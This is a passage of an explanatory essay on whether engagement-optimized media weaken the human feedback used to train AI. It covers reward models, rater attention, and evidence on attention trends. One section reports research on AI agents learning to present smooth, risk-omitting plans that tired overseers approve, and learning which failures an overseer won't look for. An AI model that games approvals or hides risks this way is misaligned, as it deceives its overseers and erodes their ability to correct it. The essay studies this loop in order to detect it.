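# How engagement-optimized media habits may degrade the human feedback used to train AI

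## How people's judgments train AI, and where attention enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and remains one stage in training chatbots. A choice between two answers carries little information about their quality unless the person choosing has read and understood both. People who worry that attention and close reading are in decline often suspect engagement-optimized media, meaning feeds and apps that choose content by its predicted clicks, watch time or return visits. If they are right, the people who judge AI answers may be judging them less well, and the models trained on those judgments may be worse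 as a result.

### One comparison

The basic unit of this feedback is the preference comparison, in which a person, called the rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The rater may be a contractor, a crowdworker paid per task by an online platform, or an ordinary user.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. Someone had asked a chatbot for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One single-sentence answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other suggested mayonnaise and mustard, said that mayonnaise is most interesting for its use as a weapon, and offered more recipes. Asked which was more helpful, the rater chose the second answer. The rater had noticed the odd phrase, since cursor tracking showed them lingering on it, but a standard training label records only which answer was preferred.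 Some projects collect more information. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three to five raters independently judged each pair and justified each choice in a sentence or two.

De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of their comparisons. The ones they used average 356 words: 84 for the prompt, 142 for the chosen answer and 130 for the rejected one. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) cites an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute, from a meta-analysis of 190 studies. At that speed, reading one comparison once takes about a minute and a half. The raters earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so one who skimmed would have finished sooner for the same money.

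### From choices to a reward model

The standard method for training AI on such choices comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Models and methods have changed a lot since, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, treats InstructGPT's steps as canonical.

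OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the company trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Even these selected raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

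The comparisons go into a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. What ties scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score is above B's, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when A scores 3 points higher.

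In training, developers use the formula in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and finding the scores that make those choices most probable. If raters pick A over B 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 1. If raters split evenly, the gap is zero, and the reward model scores the two answers equally. In practice, few pairs get close to 100 judgments, so the reward model has to learn from thousands of pairs which features of an answer are associated with being chosen.

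Raters take no part in the next stage. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model only approximates human judgment and hard optimization tends to exploit its mistakes. After the full procedure, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

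### Votes, thumbs and approvals

Besides paid comparisons, human feedback also comes from ordinary chatbot users. Lambert describes thumbs up or down on a single answer, occasional requests to choose between two answers, and votes on Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models side by side. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models. Users get no pay and usually no instructions, and they can vote on an answer they have barely looked at.

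People also judge AI when they approve or reject its actions. An AI agent, a system that runs commands, edits files or sends messages on someone's behalf, may ask for permission before it acts. The person's answer is an oversight signal, meaning a human judgment that serves to catch or correct the system's mistakes, whether or not it becomes training data. A careless approval can cause harm immediately, while a careless rating causes harm later, through training.

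AI judges, language models used in place of human raters, now also supply a good deal of the feedback. According to Lambert, academic work finds that they are about as good a source of preference data as people, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The companies have not made public how they mix the two.

### Four things called attention

"Attention" has at least four meanings in this debate, and people often take evidence about one as evidence about another.

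Psychologists usually use "attention" to mean a capacity. Sustained attention is the ability to keep attending to one task over time, as measured by a test. In a typical test, people watch for rare signals in a dull stream, and researchers have known since the 1940s that performance falls as the session goes on.

The best-known figures on everyday screen switching come from Gloria Mark and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, who followed office workers through their days, first with stopwatches and later with logging software. Eliav reports that the average time on one screen before a switch was about 150 seconds in 2004, 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds between 2016 and 2020. Mark reads the recent figures as a changed habit that has settled at a new level. The logs show when people changed windows during their own work, and a person who looks away after 47 seconds may well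 come back, so the figures don't show that raters can no longer finish a comparison that takes a minute and a half. To get from these figures to the amount of text a person can absorb, Eliav has to assume, without measurements, that total reading time per document falls from about 25 minutes in 2004 to about 5 in 2026.

The effort a person spends on a particular job also matters. Someone who can pay attention very well may still give a comparison ten seconds because the pay is low or the answers are dull. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer good enough to finish the task without the effort a careful answer needs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that a label may reflect the rater's temporary condition, such as stress, as well as the two answers being compared.

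Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, puts effort of this kind into the mathematics of the reward model. The starting point is rational inattention, an idea from economics on which people process information only as far as it seems worth the cost. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice (the quantity that Bradley-Terry equates with the score gap) as

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

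where Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would see after full deliberation, β is the attention the comparison gets, and η is a default leaning, for instance toward a familiar format. Set η to zero and take two cases. In one, the answers are nearly equal, with Δ = 0.3, and the rater reads with full attention, β = 1. In the other, one answer is much better, with Δ = 3, but the difference lies in a detail that takes work to find, and β is only 0.1. Both products come to 0.3, and in both cases raters choose the better answer about 57% of the time.

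Xing calls the first comparison hard because the answers are close and the second hard because the difference is hidden. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits the same small gap to both, so a fluent but subtly misleading answer scores almost as well as a sound one. More labels of the same kind don't help, because it's impossible to tell from choices alone whether a weak preference came from similar answers or from shallow reading. Attention surely varies from one comparison to the next, and this can change the order of the scores. If β were equally low everywhere, the scores would shrink together and keep their order. Raters' attention would therefore matter even to a developer with unlimited data, though this argument doesn't establish how attentive real raters are.

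Reading depth is how much of a text a person reads and how well they understand and connect what it says. De Langis and colleagues measured part of it by blurring all the text and having raters uncover it with the cursor. Their main measure, word coverage, is the share of words on which the cursor rested for at least 160 milliseconds. They also recorded when a rater went back to a passage. Such measures are closer to the actual rating task than a laboratory test is, but they can be ambiguous. Low coverage may mean that the rater read carelessly, or that one answer was plainly worse and the rater had seen enough.

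Poor labels can also have causes other than inattention. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe RLHF as resting on a chain of assumptions: that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' labels recovers the true signal. Decades of survey research show that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, often to be cooperative. A rater can read both answers closely, have no real view on which is more "appropriate", and pick one anyway. Inconsistent labels are therefore weak evidence of inattention unless other evidence, such as a record of the rater's reading, supports the same conclusion.

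### The claim as a chain

Whether a medium is engagement-optimized depends on how it selects content, not on its format. A short video that a friend sends is not engagement-optimized, and neither is a feed that lists posts by time. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes ranking systems that predict and maximize observable behavior: clicks, likes, shares and time spent. These systems train on what people do, then choose what they see next. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so the ranking comes to favor content that provokes them, even when people would on reflection want something else. Lerman's main cases are political polarization, mental health and crowd rankings. The paper explains what such feeds select for but leaves open whether they weaken attention.

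The claim that these media degrade AI training has four links:

1. Engagement-optimized media weaken people's attention or reading.
2. The people they affect are the ones who give feedback to AI.
3. Their feedback is worse for it.
4. Training passes the errors on to the model.

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that four language models reasoned worse after further training on junk posts from Twitter/X. This effect comes from the text the models were trained on and doesn't involve raters' judgment or attention.

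Each link needs its own evidence. Showing that media has an effect requires experiments that change what people watch or scroll and then test them, since a correlation alone could mean that distractible people spend longer on feeds. Findings about teenagers or the general public may not apply to raters. The 300 crowdworkers in the study by de Langis and colleagues were 39 years old on average and had approval ratings of at least 95% on their platform, and OpenAI used a test to select its contractors. To show that feedback suffers, a study has to compare raters' attention or reading with the quality of their own labels. The last link requires training models on better and worse labels and comparing them. Random errors may affect the models quite differently from errors that lean one way.

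No published study appears to have tested the whole chain directly by comparing raters' media habits with the quality of their labels. A chain like this is also less likely to hold than it seems. If each of four links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24% chance.

McNeill similarly argues that work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) assumes evaluators' mental capacities stay stable, when they are declining. However, McNeill's feedback loop starts with people's use of AI. Evidence for it could help show whether weaker evaluators give worse feedback and whether models learn their errors, but it would not show that feeds or short videos had weakened anyone.

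## The case that raters are getting worse, and the two main replies

People who see problems with human feedback disagree about the cause. McNeill and others make the decline argument, that evaluators are losing abilities that good judgment depends on. One reply is that raters are as able as ever but judge badly because of their working conditions, including pay, speed, interfaces and vague questions. Another is that developers can contain the damage by averaging out bad labels, screening out bad raters or getting their feedback elsewhere. More than one of these arguments can be true, but they call for different remedies. Better pay won't restore an ability that people have lost, and raters who give up short videos will still rush if they earn more by rushing.

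### Evaluators who change

If evaluators' abilities are falling, as McNeill argues, the training procedure does not detect it. Evaluators keep supplying labels, and the reward model fits them as before.

McNeill's variable M(t), or meaning-making capacity over time, combines sustained analytical reasoning, intentional agency (roughly, acting on one's own purposes), narrative coherence, emotional regulation and temporal integration. McNeill bases its behavior on tipping-point research, where a standard example is a clear lake that receives more and more fertilizer. For years little happens, then a small addition turns the water murky, and cutting the fertilizer back to its earlier level doesn't clear it. McNeill thinks human capacity has similar thresholds and is similarly slow to recover. People who have lost some of this capacity are also worse at noticing the loss.

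That last property would matter most for AI training. Developers often check raters by comparing them with one another or with the company's own staff. If everyone declines together, they can keep agreeing while their judgments get worse. McNeill cites a 2026 analysis by Sharma and colleagues of more than a million conversations with AI, in which exchanges with more potential to disempower the user received higher approval ratings. This is a good reason to doubt that approval tracks what is good for people, but it's weaker evidence of decline, since people may have approved of the wrong things just as often twenty years ago.

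Part of McNeill's evidence comes from a meta-analysis of short-video use, but Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, comes closer to making a claim about media. Lahlou argues that platforms designed for engagement give people more information than they can weigh, and that overloaded people make quick judgments instead of reasoning slowly and effortfully, and skim instead of reading deeply. People then become less able to say what they value and to defend it. This gives AI developers poorer human input, and their systems may drift away from human goals.

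Lahlou is writing about whole societies, including voters and regulators, and doesn't apply the argument to paid raters comparing two answers. How well it applies to them probably depends on the question. Deciding whether an answer about abortion is fair takes much more reflection on one's values than choosing the better burger recipe.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, turn a related idea into equations. They track human cognitive capacity (H), the quality of the data people and AI produce, and the capability of models trained on that data. The equation for people is

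rate of change of H = a(1 − u) − b × u × H + r

where u is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, a is how fast capacity grows with use, b is how fast reliance wears it down, and r is outside help such as education. H settles where growth and loss balance, at (a(1 − u) + r) / (b × u). With a and b set to 1 and no outside help, H settles at 4 when people hand over a fifth of their thinking, at 1 when they hand over half, and at 0.25 when they hand over four fifths.

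Wu and colleagues describe a loop in which people affect data, data affects models and models affect people, with a critical level of reliance beyond which a healthy state becomes unstable. Their printed equations don't fully support this description. Neither data quality nor model capability appears in the equation for H, so the loop doesn't close. For any fixed u above zero, the three equations have a single resting point, which is always stable, so greater reliance makes things worse gradually, with no tipping point. Wu and colleagues also assume the harm to human thinking, through the term with b, rather than derive it. They call the model conceptual and say it is not a quantitatively validated account of cognition or society. The model is useful for showing what someone would have to measure, above all b.

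### Eliav's effective context span

Eliav goes further and puts numbers on the decline. The measure is the effective context span, the amount of text over which a reader in ordinary digital conditions shows reliable comprehension and recall. Eliav counts it in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, at 1.33 tokens per English word. This allows a comparison with a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The formula is

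span = S × R × C

S is the total time in seconds that someone spends reading one document, including returns after interruptions. R is reading speed, which at 238 words a minute is 238 × 1.33 / 60, or 5.28 tokens a second. C is a "comprehension scaling factor" for rereading. A value of 2 means that, by going back over passages, a reader takes in twice as much text as in one straight pass, and a value near 1 means the reader hardly goes back.

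- For 2004: 1,515 seconds × 5.28 × 2.0 ≈ 16,000 tokens
- For 2026: 284 seconds × 5.28 × 1.2 ≈ 1,800 tokens

By early 2026, the largest context window in Eliav's main comparison was 2 million tokens, about 1,100 times the human figure. Eliav concedes that this compares a machine's maximum with a person's average.

Reading speed is the same in both years, so the ninefold drop comes entirely from the other two inputs. Reading time falls by a factor of 5.3 and the rereading factor by 1.7. Both are Eliav's assumptions.

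Eliav's estimates of reading time are based on Gloria Mark's measurements of how long people stay on one screen, which stayed level from 2016 until the series ended in 2020. To convert these to reading time, Eliav has to guess how often people return to a document. The 1,515 seconds for 2004 amount to about ten visits of 150 seconds. Eliav assumes about 600 seconds for 2020, or nearly 13 visits of 47 seconds, and 284 seconds for 2026, or about six visits of the same length. By these figures, people returned to a document more often in 2020 than in 2004, and less than half as often in 2026 as in 2020.

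Eliav attributes the later fall to shorter formats and to AI-assisted work, which gives people less need to go back to the source. But someone who reads less of a report because a chatbot has summarized it may still be perfectly able to read it. Eliav also admits that the estimate is somewhat circular, since it uses an effect of AI to measure a gap that AI is supposed to widen.

Eliav's year-by-year table starts at 13,500 tokens in 2017 and drops by exactly 1,500 every year until 2023. The span shrinks by a third between 2017 and 2020, even though the screen data were flat over that period. The table also doesn't match the formula. With 600 seconds of reading, a span of 9,000 tokens in 2020 requires a rereading factor of 2.8, well above the 2.0 that Eliav assigns to 2004. A factor of 2.0 gives a span of about 6,300 tokens.

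Eliav tests how much the conclusion depends on the rereading factor and finds that the span falls under all six sets of values tried. Even with the factor fixed at 2.0, the span ends at 3,000 tokens in 2026. But all six sets use the same steep fall in reading time. If people are instead assumed to always make ten visits to a document and reread as much as they did in 2004, so that only the measured screen times change, the span drops to about 5,000 tokens by 2016 and stays there through the end of the data. This version still relies on a guess about visits, but its decline ends years before ChatGPT.

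1,800 tokens is about 1,350 words, or almost four comparisons of the average length in the study by de Langis and colleagues. Even if that figure is right, it suggests trouble mainly for people who review long reports, large code changes or the logs of an AI agent, and much less for people who compare two short answers. Eliav's own worry about oversight is likewise that standard review breaks down when an AI system draws on far more text than the reviewer can inspect.

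Eliav disagrees with McNeill about what started the decline, naming social media design and smartphone habits as the main causes up to 2020. In Eliav's account, AI then contributes through a "delegation feedback loop". As AI improves, people hand over easier and easier tasks, down to two-sentence emails. Their abilities weaken from lack of practice, so they hand over more. Eliav says nobody has tested this by following the same people through years of AI use, and considers this gap the weakest part of the argument.

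### How a system could learn to be easy to approve

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose a mechanism by which weaker judgment could get into a model, in the case of the approvals that people give to AI agents. McNeill's variable and Eliav's formula don't describe this step in detail. The paper builds on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the current situation, so the operator is badly prepared to take over when the machine fails.

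Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to training. Developers often judge agents by completed tasks, user disapproval and other traces of user behavior, and may use the same signals for retraining. An alert overseer reads a plan and sometimes withholds approval, but one who is tired or has lost track of the work approves quickly, perhaps because the explanation sounds fluent. If the developer counts both kinds of approval as success, training favors whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These outputs give people less reason to read closely, so they scrutinize the next round even less.

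This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever raters approve actions that are incorrect or that no one has checked. Mitchell and colleagues write that the rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They also worry that agents could learn which failures a given overseer is unlikely to look for, and limit their mistakes to those.

An example with invented numbers shows what the loop requires. Suppose an agent can present a plan candidly, with its risks, or smoothly, without them. Alert people approve 80% of the candid plans and 50% of the smooth ones. Tired people judge a plan by how it reads, and approve 70% of the candid plans and 95% of the smooth ones. If tired people make 60% of the decisions, candid plans win approval 74% of the time and smooth plans 77%, so training favors leaving the risks out. With these numbers, training starts to favor smooth plans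 when tired people make about 55% of the decisions.

Suppose that tired people approve everything. With 60% of them tired, candid plans succeed 92% of the time and smooth plans 80%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 12, but training still favors candor, so tiredness alone only weakens the signal. The loop also requires tired people to prefer something, such as fluency or brevity, that careful people would see through. Mitchell and colleagues think tired people do have such preferences, since people often take a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. They present the loop as a possibility that follows from such findings, and suggest checking for it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or more skimmable as its user shows signs of fatigue.

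Mitchell and colleagues blame the use of AI for the loss of skill and vigilance, and they summarize their account as "Oversight degrades the overseer." Feeds and short videos have no part in it. But their loop would work just as well if social media had already weakened the overseers, and it would also work if the overseers' abilities were intact and they were only tired after forty requests in an afternoon.

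An obvious objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorize a chain of actions as it unfolds, which takes much more effort to follow. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The tasks do differ, but this shows that adapting is hard, not that it's impossible. The paper's evidence of actual harm to people's abilities comes partly from users' own reports and one brain-recording study of essay writing, which is weak support for a claim about lasting decline.

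### Blaming the job

Much of what looks like weak attention could come from how companies buy raters' work. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that human data platforms put speed, scale and efficiency first and erode workers' own motivation to do good work. They say these flaws have always existed, and that language models have recently made them worse by giving workers an easy shortcut.

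Their argument has two parts, one about how the work is organized and one about how it is rewarded. To collect labels quickly, a platform splits a job into tiny pieces that many people can do at once, which Santy and colleagues compare to Ford's assembly line. A task that began as deliberate thinking becomes a fast routine, and workers lose sight of what it is for. A factory can inspect its parts for defects, but there is often no immediate way to tell whether a worker thought about a label, so quality can slip for a long time before anyone notices.

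Pay per task adds to the pressure to skim. At the rate de Langis and colleagues paid, not counting the tutorial, a rater who read every comparison once through would make about $12 an hour, while one who spent 30 seconds on each would make $36. That difference is enough to explain why some people would skim, even if attention spans aren't shrinking.

The usual remedy is to pay more for good work. Santy and colleagues accept that pay can increase effort, but doubt that it's enough. They cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked to draw. Some were promised a reward for drawing and got it, some got a reward as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. Judges rated the drawings of the children who expected a reward slightly lower, and once the rewards stopped, those children spent less of their free time drawing than the others did. Psychologists call this the overjustification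 effect. People who are paid for something they enjoy may come to see the pay as their reason for doing it.

Santy and colleagues see the same thing on data platforms. As interest fades, data collectors raise the pay and tighten the controls. Workers respond by finding the most efficient way through the task, so quality drops and the collectors tighten the controls again. Santy and colleagues would rather design settings where people want to take part, citing Wikipedia, where unpaid volunteers produce careful work, and games that yield useful data as a by-product.

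The part about rewards fits rating work less well than the part about fragmentation. The children liked drawing before anyone rewarded them for it, but few people compared chatbot answers for fun before it was a job, so raters may have little enthusiasm that pay could reduce. Wikipedia's editors also pick their own topics, while a developer needs judgments on whatever prompts it has. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that no game for collecting machine-learning data has lasted. Still, none of this affects the basic prediction of the working-conditions reply, which is that the same person should read more closely when the task, the pay or the interface changes.

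A question's wording can make a label unreliable even when the rater is trying hard. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. All three can read attentively and still disagree every time. Asking each of them again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would give the same answer as before. The developer has to fix the question, since more careful raters would only apply their own meanings of the word more faithfully.

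Other questions make people work out a preference on the spot. Whether a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity seems balanced or evasive may depend on which thought comes to mind first, so the same rater can score it high one day and low the next. Ghafouri and colleagues expect labels to reflect real preferences when one answer is plainly better and everyone understands what "better" means. The problem arises in judgments about harm, appropriateness and political balance, on which AI safety training depends heavily. To the objection that raters may simply be inattentive, they reply that the inconsistency they found in two datasets persists among raters who pass attention checks. That counts against inattention as the whole explanation, though a rater can pass an obvious check and still skim everything else.

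### Why the damage might stay small

Containment is a set of working assumptions that hardly anyone seems to defend as a complete position. Critics have written down some of these assumptions in order to answer them. The oldest is that errors cancel out. If each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. If attention declined and each rater fell to 60%, a developer would need about 23 raters per comparison to get back to 84%. That is expensive but possible, and in practice a reward model can get much of the same benefit by learning from many similar comparisons.

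Adding raters reduces random error, because mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove systematic error, which goes in the same direction each time. If most hurried raters miss a flaw in a polished answer, for example, each may be right only 40% of the time. A majority vote of five such raters would then be right about 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on one.

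A more sophisticated version of the argument is that a developer can extend the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate reliability for each rater, so that the choices of someone who clicks at random count for almost nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such tools exist but object that different failures need different treatment. They say a developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but should reword a question whose answers depend on its phrasing. They also report that the inconsistency in one dataset leaned toward judging content less harmful. Standard noise models handle that pattern poorly, and estimating each rater's reliability doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share.

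Developers can also choose better raters. Some projects have been far more careful than people who dismiss human feedback sometimes assume. For WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, most of the contractors had degrees. They worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that staff checked by hand, and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison, with the model's sources in front of them. By contrast, in *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment*, a LessWrong forum discussion about whether human feedback can give AI the right goals, one contributor wrote that developers hire crowdworkers and "have them think for like a few seconds" about the task.

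A sceptic could reply that WebGPT's contractors came from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and that ten minutes isn't long for a difficult question. But if a company can select for careful reading and pay for the time it takes, a fall in the average person's attention needn't affect its data. It would raise the company's costs instead, because fewer applicants would pass. Experts are a less certain protection than they seem, because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, expert users also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their specialty, such as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language.

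Developers can instead use less human judgment. Santy and colleagues name Dubois and colleagues (2024) as advocates of replacing human contributors altogether. AI judges don't get bored, and for some tasks a program can check the result, for instance by running code or comparing a sum with the known answer. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such methods will make preference data less important, but say that people's preferences remain central for now to safety training, personalization and evaluation, where no program can look up the right answer. An AI judge trained on human labels may also have learned their systematic errors, and can then repeat them across millions of comparisons with no one checking. Mitchell and colleagues add that the move toward AI feedback makes it harder to count on people to correct a system that has gone wrong.

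All these protections work best on feedback that a company collects deliberately. They apply much less to ordinary users, whom nobody screens and who may be the only people to see the answers they rate. They hardly apply to approvals of an agent's actions, because usually only one person is there to approve, and the action goes ahead before anyone could take a majority vote.

### The questions of fact between them

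Much of the disagreement comes down to matters that researchers can measure.

1. Have attention and reading declined, and did engagement-optimized media cause it? The media version of the decline argument needs a yes to both. If the decline is real but comes from the use of AI, McNeill and Mitchell and colleagues could be right and the case against feeds and short videos would still fail. The two replies can survive either answer.

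2. How closely do raters read, and how much does that change with the task? If the same people read far more carefully when a company changes the pay, the interface or the question, working conditions explain a large part of the problem. If they skim even when they have time, good pay and a clear question, lost ability becomes a more plausible explanation.

3. Are crowdworkers less attentive than they used to be? Low-quality work that has been just as common for fifteen years would fit the complaint of Santy and colleagues about the way platforms operate. A steady worsening on similar tasks at similar pay would fit the decline argument better, provided that bots, AI-written answers and changes in who signs up don't account for it.

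4. Do careless labels err at random or lean one way, and how much of the error does a trained model pick up? Averaging deals with the random part. Both the approval loop and the more serious forms of the decline argument depend on a lean, toward answers that are fluent, long, confident or agreeable.

5. How much of the feedback that shapes models comes from people whom nobody selects or checks? If companies rely mainly on screened experts and automatic tests, a decline in the general public's attention would matter little for training. The more they learn from users' votes and approvals, the more directly the public's habits affect the models.

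## Whether attention has declined and whether media are the cause

Whether attention has declined over time and whether feeds and short videos have harmed it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Attention could have declined because people sleep less, even if feeds did no harm. Feeds could also do harm that better schooling makes up for, so that average attention stays the same.

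In a 2021 survey of more than 2,000 British adults, almost half believed their own attention span had shrunk, and two thirds believed young people's had. Scientific American's *How to recover your shrinking attention span* compares these beliefs with decades of laboratory tests and finds little sign that the underlying ability has changed. A blog post, *Attention Spans Aren't Shrinking*, suggests that people may feel otherwise because phones make it easier for the mind to wander and also make the wandering easier to notice, as when a dinner companion picks up a phone instead of daydreaming.

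The most famous claim in the debate is that human attention spans fell from 12 seconds to 8, one second less than a goldfish's. It comes from a 2015 Microsoft marketing report. When the journalist Simon Maybin contacted the sources behind the claim, none could find any supporting research.

### What Gloria Mark measured

Mark's figures for the time office workers spend on one screen (150 seconds in 2004, 75 in 2012 and 47 from 2016 on) are much better than that. *Have Attention Spans Been Declining?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, cites Mark's 2023 book for a 2016 median of 40 seconds. Others got similar results with logging software. A team at Microsoft Research found an average of 50 seconds for 20 software developers, and one of Mark's students found 44 seconds for 50 office workers in various jobs. The recent level therefore looks reliable.

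The comparison with 2004 is less reliable. According to *Attention Spans Aren't Shrinking*, an observer with a stopwatch timed task changes in the first study, while the later studies used software that logged every change of the active window. Suppose someone writes for 50 seconds, checks a source in another window for 50 seconds, and then writes for another 50. The observer might record one stretch of 150 seconds, while the software would record three of 50 seconds. The change in method alone could therefore produce the whole measured decline.

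A change in measurement method can't explain the drop from 75 to 47 seconds, because the 2012 and 2016 studies both used logging. But they covered only 14 and 40 people, at different companies, and some jobs need more windows than others. Logs of raters at work would have the same problem, because a careful rater who opens a new tab to check a claim in an answer would look the same as a distracted one who opens it to read email.

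Mark told The Independent that "attention spans have decreased over a 20-year period". Mark's data support this if "attention span" means the time people spend on a screen before they switch, but they don't show that people have become unable to stay longer. When researchers cut off office workers' email, the workers stayed on each screen significantly longer, which is hard to explain if they had lost the ability.

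Mark's own account is mostly about habit. People interrupt themselves about as often as something else interrupts them, and they often interrupt themselves more when outside interruptions decrease. Mark also finds that people who switch rapidly between tasks make more errors, take longer on each one and feel more stressed. This habit could affect ratings even if people's capacity for attention were intact, since raters who work at home have an inbox and a phone within reach like anyone else.

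The timing suggests that short videos are not the main cause. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people up to age 25, dates TikTok's worldwide launch to 2018 and the arrival of Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts to 2020. Most of the increase in switching happened before 2016, and Mark's average hardly changed between then and 2021. Older social media feeds are therefore a more plausible cause, as are email and workplace chat, which don't select content to hold attention.

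### Concentration tests since 1990

To find out whether capacity has changed, researchers need results from the same test over many years. Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2023), in *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?*, collected them for the d2 test, which dates from 1962. (The Flynn effect is the change in IQ scores from one generation to the next, which for most abilities has been a rise.)

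In the d2 test, people scan a sheet of closely packed letters and cross out every "d" that has exactly two dashes around it, ignoring every "p" and every other "d". They get 20 seconds for each line of 47 characters, which is usually too little time to finish it, and the whole test takes 8 to 10 minutes. The concentration score is the number of correct marks minus the number of wrong ones. The task is dull, so it's a reasonable test of whether people can make themselves concentrate.

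Andrzejewski and colleagues found 287 separate groups of healthy people, 21,291 people in all, who took the paper version of the test between 1990 and 2021. The groups came from 32 countries, with more than a third from Germany and about 7% from the United States. The researchers then checked whether a group's average score depended on the year of testing, giving larger groups more weight.

Adults' concentration scores rose, but the effect was small and fragile. The year explained about 5% of the variation between groups, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used a method less sensitive to unusual groups. In German-speaking countries alone, where the samples are more alike, it was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A second score, which combines speed and accuracy, drifted slightly downward in adults and clearly fell in one analysis of the German-speaking groups.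 These results don't prove that adults' concentration improved, but they show no sign of the steep drop in Eliav's numbers.

But Eliav was estimating how much people read in ordinary conditions, so both could be right if people can concentrate as well as before but choose to do it less.

The results for children are less reassuring. Their concentration scores showed no clear trend between 2003 and 2020. The estimated yearly gain was nearly the same as for adults (1.12 against 1.17), but it was based on fewer groups and couldn't be distinguished from zero. Children made more errors over time and also seemed to work somewhat faster. Andrzejewski and colleagues think children have become more impulsive test-takers who favor speed over accuracy. That sounds a lot like skimming, but the rise in errors is based on about 33 groups and doesn't appear in the German-speaking ones. The researchers suggest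 several possible causes, including instructions that stress speed and a more permissive society, but they can't distinguish between them with their data.

They also looked at internet use and found no consistent pattern. They measured it as the share of a country's population that had been online in the past three months, which counts someone who checks the weather once a week the same as someone who scrolls for five hours a day.

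The d2 results are only partial evidence about raters. The test's ten minutes are relevant to rating, since they are long enough to read about six comparisons of average length, but they are much shorter than an afternoon of rating. The test also measures how people perform when asked to try, and raters may not try as hard. The data end in 2021, soon after Reels and Shorts appeared.

Comparing two long answers also requires working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Andrzejewski and colleagues cite conflicting results on whether it has changed, with gains in some studies and declines in others. Edward Vogel, a psychologist at the University of Chicago who has tested college students for 20 years, describes their attention as "remarkably stable across decades", according to *Attention Spans Aren't Shrinking*. The neuroscientist Nilli Lavie, however, thinks that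 constant switching could shrink parts of the frontal cortex through lack of exercise. Lavie has found that people with more grey matter in these areas are better at resisting distraction, but has no data showing that switching has shrunk them.

### Comparing heavy and light viewers

Media could have harmed attention even if average attention has stayed level, because something else could have offset their effect. Many researchers have taken the obvious approach of comparing heavy users of digital media with light users (Education Next, 2025).

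*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), the largest summary of such work on short videos, proposes that these videos affect attention in two ways. First, people get used to fast, exciting material, so slower activities such as reading feel duller and take more effort. Second, the quick rewards make people more eager for the next one, and swiping trains them to drop anything that isn't immediately interesting.

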